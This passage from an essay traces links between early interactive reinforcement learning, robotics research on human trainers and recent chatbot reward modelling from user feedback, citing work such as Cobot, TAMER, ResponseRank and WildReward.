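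This count is rough, since a title may not mention the signals a paper uses, and robotics researchers often submit their work elsewhere. Still, it suggests that machine-learning researchers responded more readily to the general theme of human feedback than to the particular signals the organisers had listed. Theory and simulations are also easier to produce by a workshop deadline than recordings of people's faces. Kaufmann and colleagues note that many RLHF studies use simulated feedback, and suggest this may be because collecting feedback from people is difficult in practice.

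Robotics researchers held their own workshop, on human-interactive robot learning, at the 2022 Human-Robot Interaction conference. Its organisers included Taylor Kessler Faulkner, who spoke at the ICML workshop a year later, and Kim Baraka. In 2026, Baraka and other researchers asked people why they would hold back feedback from a robot in training, so the study of trainers has continued in robotics while language-model research has grown.

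### Older ideas in recent chatbot research

Findings that weren't needed when people were paid to compare answers become relevant again when companies learn from ordinary users. These users don't have to respond, and they may react to an answer several messages later.

Recent work on chatbot records draws on information retrieval. The ImplicitRM paper compares its method with inverse propensity weighting, and Joachims, an information retrieval researcher, helped develop the method that learns from users' edits.

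Links to interactive reinforcement learning are harder to find, and some depend on individual researchers. For example, Timo Kaufmann led the survey that begins with Cobot and TAMER, and also led the development of ResponseRank, an attempt to use response times in reward models for chatbots. Yannick Metz and colleagues, who wrote the taxonomy of feedback types, presented software at the 2023 workshop for collecting several types of feedback.

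Similar concerns have sometimes reappeared without an obvious connection. Cobot's designers worried that a few enthusiasts would dominate its training. Twenty-five years later, WildReward reported that the same amount of feedback produced a better reward model when it came from more users.
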